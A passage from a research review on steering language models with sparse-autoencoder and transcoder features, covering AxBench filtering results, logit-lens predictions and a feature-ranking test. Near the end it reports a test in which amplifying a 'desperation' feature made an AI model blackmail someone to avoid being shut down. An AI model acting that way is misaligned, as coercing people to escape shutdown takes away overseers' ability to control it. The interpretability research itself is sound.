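| ReFT-r1, published result | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, published result | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, published result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain from filtering as two- to threefold. Their best scores are 2.9 times the published SAE results at layer 20 and 3.4 times at layer 31. But their own features scored much higher than the published ones even before filtering. Filtering then multiplied their scores by only 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement over the published result was already there before filtering.

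They suggest the higher baseline may come from a different sample of instructions or unstable ratings by the judge. They also used a different language model as the judge and a different rule for choosing steering strengths. The unfiltered features are the fairer comparison because they went through the same procedure as the filtered ones.

Filtering out a feature also removes its concept from the test, because each concept has only one feature. Suppose half of the features score 0.1 and the other half 0.486. The average is 0.293, and dropping the weaker half raises it to 0.486 without improving steering for any concept. Filtering is fine for finding features that steer well, but it makes the comparison with LoRA and prompting unfair, because their averages include the concepts that the filter removed. Scoring every method on only the remaining concepts could fix this.

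Another reason for the low SAE scores may be that AxBench takes its concepts from existing feature labels, which often describe the text that activates a feature. In a study of 215 Gemma 2 features, *From Input to Output* found that 70.7% promoted something different from what activated them. For example, an early feature that responds to "progress" promoted British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". A judge looking for the concept of progress in the steered text would give this feature a low score, even if its effect was reliable.

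### Later tests of the filter

*From Input to Output* comes closest to a replication. It applied the output-score filter to 500 concept-feature pairs from layer 20 of the smaller Gemma 2 2B, following the official AxBench procedure. The unfiltered features scored 0.140, and the filter did not improve that score.

The study compared filters across different shares of retained pairs, using the same generated texts each time. It also tested a filter in which a language model judged each feature from descriptions of its inputs and its measured effects. On a summary measure of the whole comparison, this filter did 30.5% better than the output score and 23.2% better than no filter, which implies that the output score did about 6% worse than no filter.

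The study describes its result as consistent with the gains on the 9B model. The two experiments used different models, judges, instructions and steering strengths. In the 2B model, strong steering soon made the text repetitive, and features with high output scores produced fluent answers less reliably. A repetitive answer may contain all the right words and still get a low score, so a feature's logit weights can correctly predict its effect on tokens even if the feature isn't useful for steering.

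*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) had more success with Gemma 2 2B. It selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in the next token, which raised the average AxBench score from 0.133 to 0.328. The relative gain was smallest for Gemma 2 9B. In the 2B model, the strength of a feature's effect on the output may be a better way to select features than whether the effect falls on the tokens with the highest logit weights, but the two studies did not compare their filters on the same features.

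In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that filtering features by output score helped only modestly in Gemma 2 9B. They labelled features by matching their activations to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, so a feature that was often active in posts tagged "baseball" would get that label. They then dropped features with output scores below 0.001. With some sets of tags, the remaining features steered about as well as LoRA, though prompting was still better. When steered with an "alcohol" feature, the model correctly answered a question about saying "good evening" in French, then added a warning about drinking too much.

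Removing the output score from this procedure did little harm, which surprised Jørgensen and Hansen because the remaining steps used only what activates a feature. The choice of labels may explain this. Text about baseball is usually followed by more text about baseball, so a topic feature could easily have similar inputs and effects. The result does not show that relying on activating text would work as well for a feature that promotes a particular word after many unrelated topics. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with its SAEs.

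A high output score does not guarantee an effect on more complex behaviour either. The features in *Look Before You Steer* had all passed a similar filter, yet for nearly half of those at layer 36 of Gemma 2 9B, even the strongest steering did not raise the model's refusal rate by at least ten percentage points. Features whose decoder directions were close to those of many other features tended to need less steering. The study suggests that amplifying one of them also amplifies its neighbours, an effect that a single feature's logit weights cannot fully describe.

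Evidence from other steering vectors is more favourable to the logit lens. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the plain logit lens strongly predicts how effective steering will be. It also implies that SAE features should be most useful where a model represents a concept but has not yet aligned it with the output. If so, some of the best features for steering would have uninformative logit weights.

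### Features with similar top tokens

Even a correct list of the tokens a feature promotes may not show whether the feature produces an answer or only accompanies it. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) studied this problem in Anthropic's models, using features from a cross-layer transcoder. They present the work, published in *Circuits Updates*, as preliminary.

In one experiment, a model was asked for the colour of grass in one word. Two features in similar middle layers were active on the same token of the prompt. Both had top tokens related to green and were most active in computer code about the colour green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other did not change it.

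To explain the difference, Goel and colleagues looked at which later features each one influenced and ranked them by connection strength, adjusted for how often the features were active together. The feature that changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other was connected to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages.

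This suggested a prompt on which the second feature should matter. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting the feature changed the model's answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). The effect did involve green, but the "green" tokens at the top of the feature's list were not enough to tell that the feature affected numerical codes.

They then collected ten groups of three to five features with similar top tokens and activating examples. In each group, inhibiting only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features by how likely they were to be the one. The score is

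(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

so 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Activating examples | 0.457 |
| Activating examples and top tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The top tokens barely helped, while the later features helped more. Even with all the information, the correct feature would rank about 2.4 out of five on average, compared with 3 for guessing.

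Goel and colleagues deliberately chose groups of features with similar top tokens, so the test was unlikely to show a large benefit from using those tokens. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well top tokens would distinguish features chosen at random. With only ten groups, the exact differences between the scores are also uncertain.

The problem can still matter in practice, because someone choosing which feature to monitor could easily pick the wrong one from the token lists. In another example, the researchers compared several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a test in which an AI assistant can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally refuses. Amplifying one feature made it blackmail the person. Amplifying the other candidates did not, although two that the researchers compared closely had similar top tokens. The effective feature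 was connected to later features about acting on desperation.

The "green" features were in the middle layers, where much of a feature's influence passes through later features. Logit weights leave out this indirect influence, so the result is roughly what the calculation predicts. The same confusion should be less common near the output. A feature after the last layer has no later features to influence, so two such features with nearly identical logit weights across the whole vocabulary must have nearly the same effect at equal strength, apart from any difference in rescaling. They could still be active in different texts.

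A version of the ranking test for late layers would show whether top tokens become more informative there. It should measure changes in logits as well as changes in the answer, because a feature can have the effect its logit weights predict without changing the answer. For example, if "Green" leads "Red" by 8 logits, removing a late feature that contributes 3 of them leaves "Green" ahead by 5.
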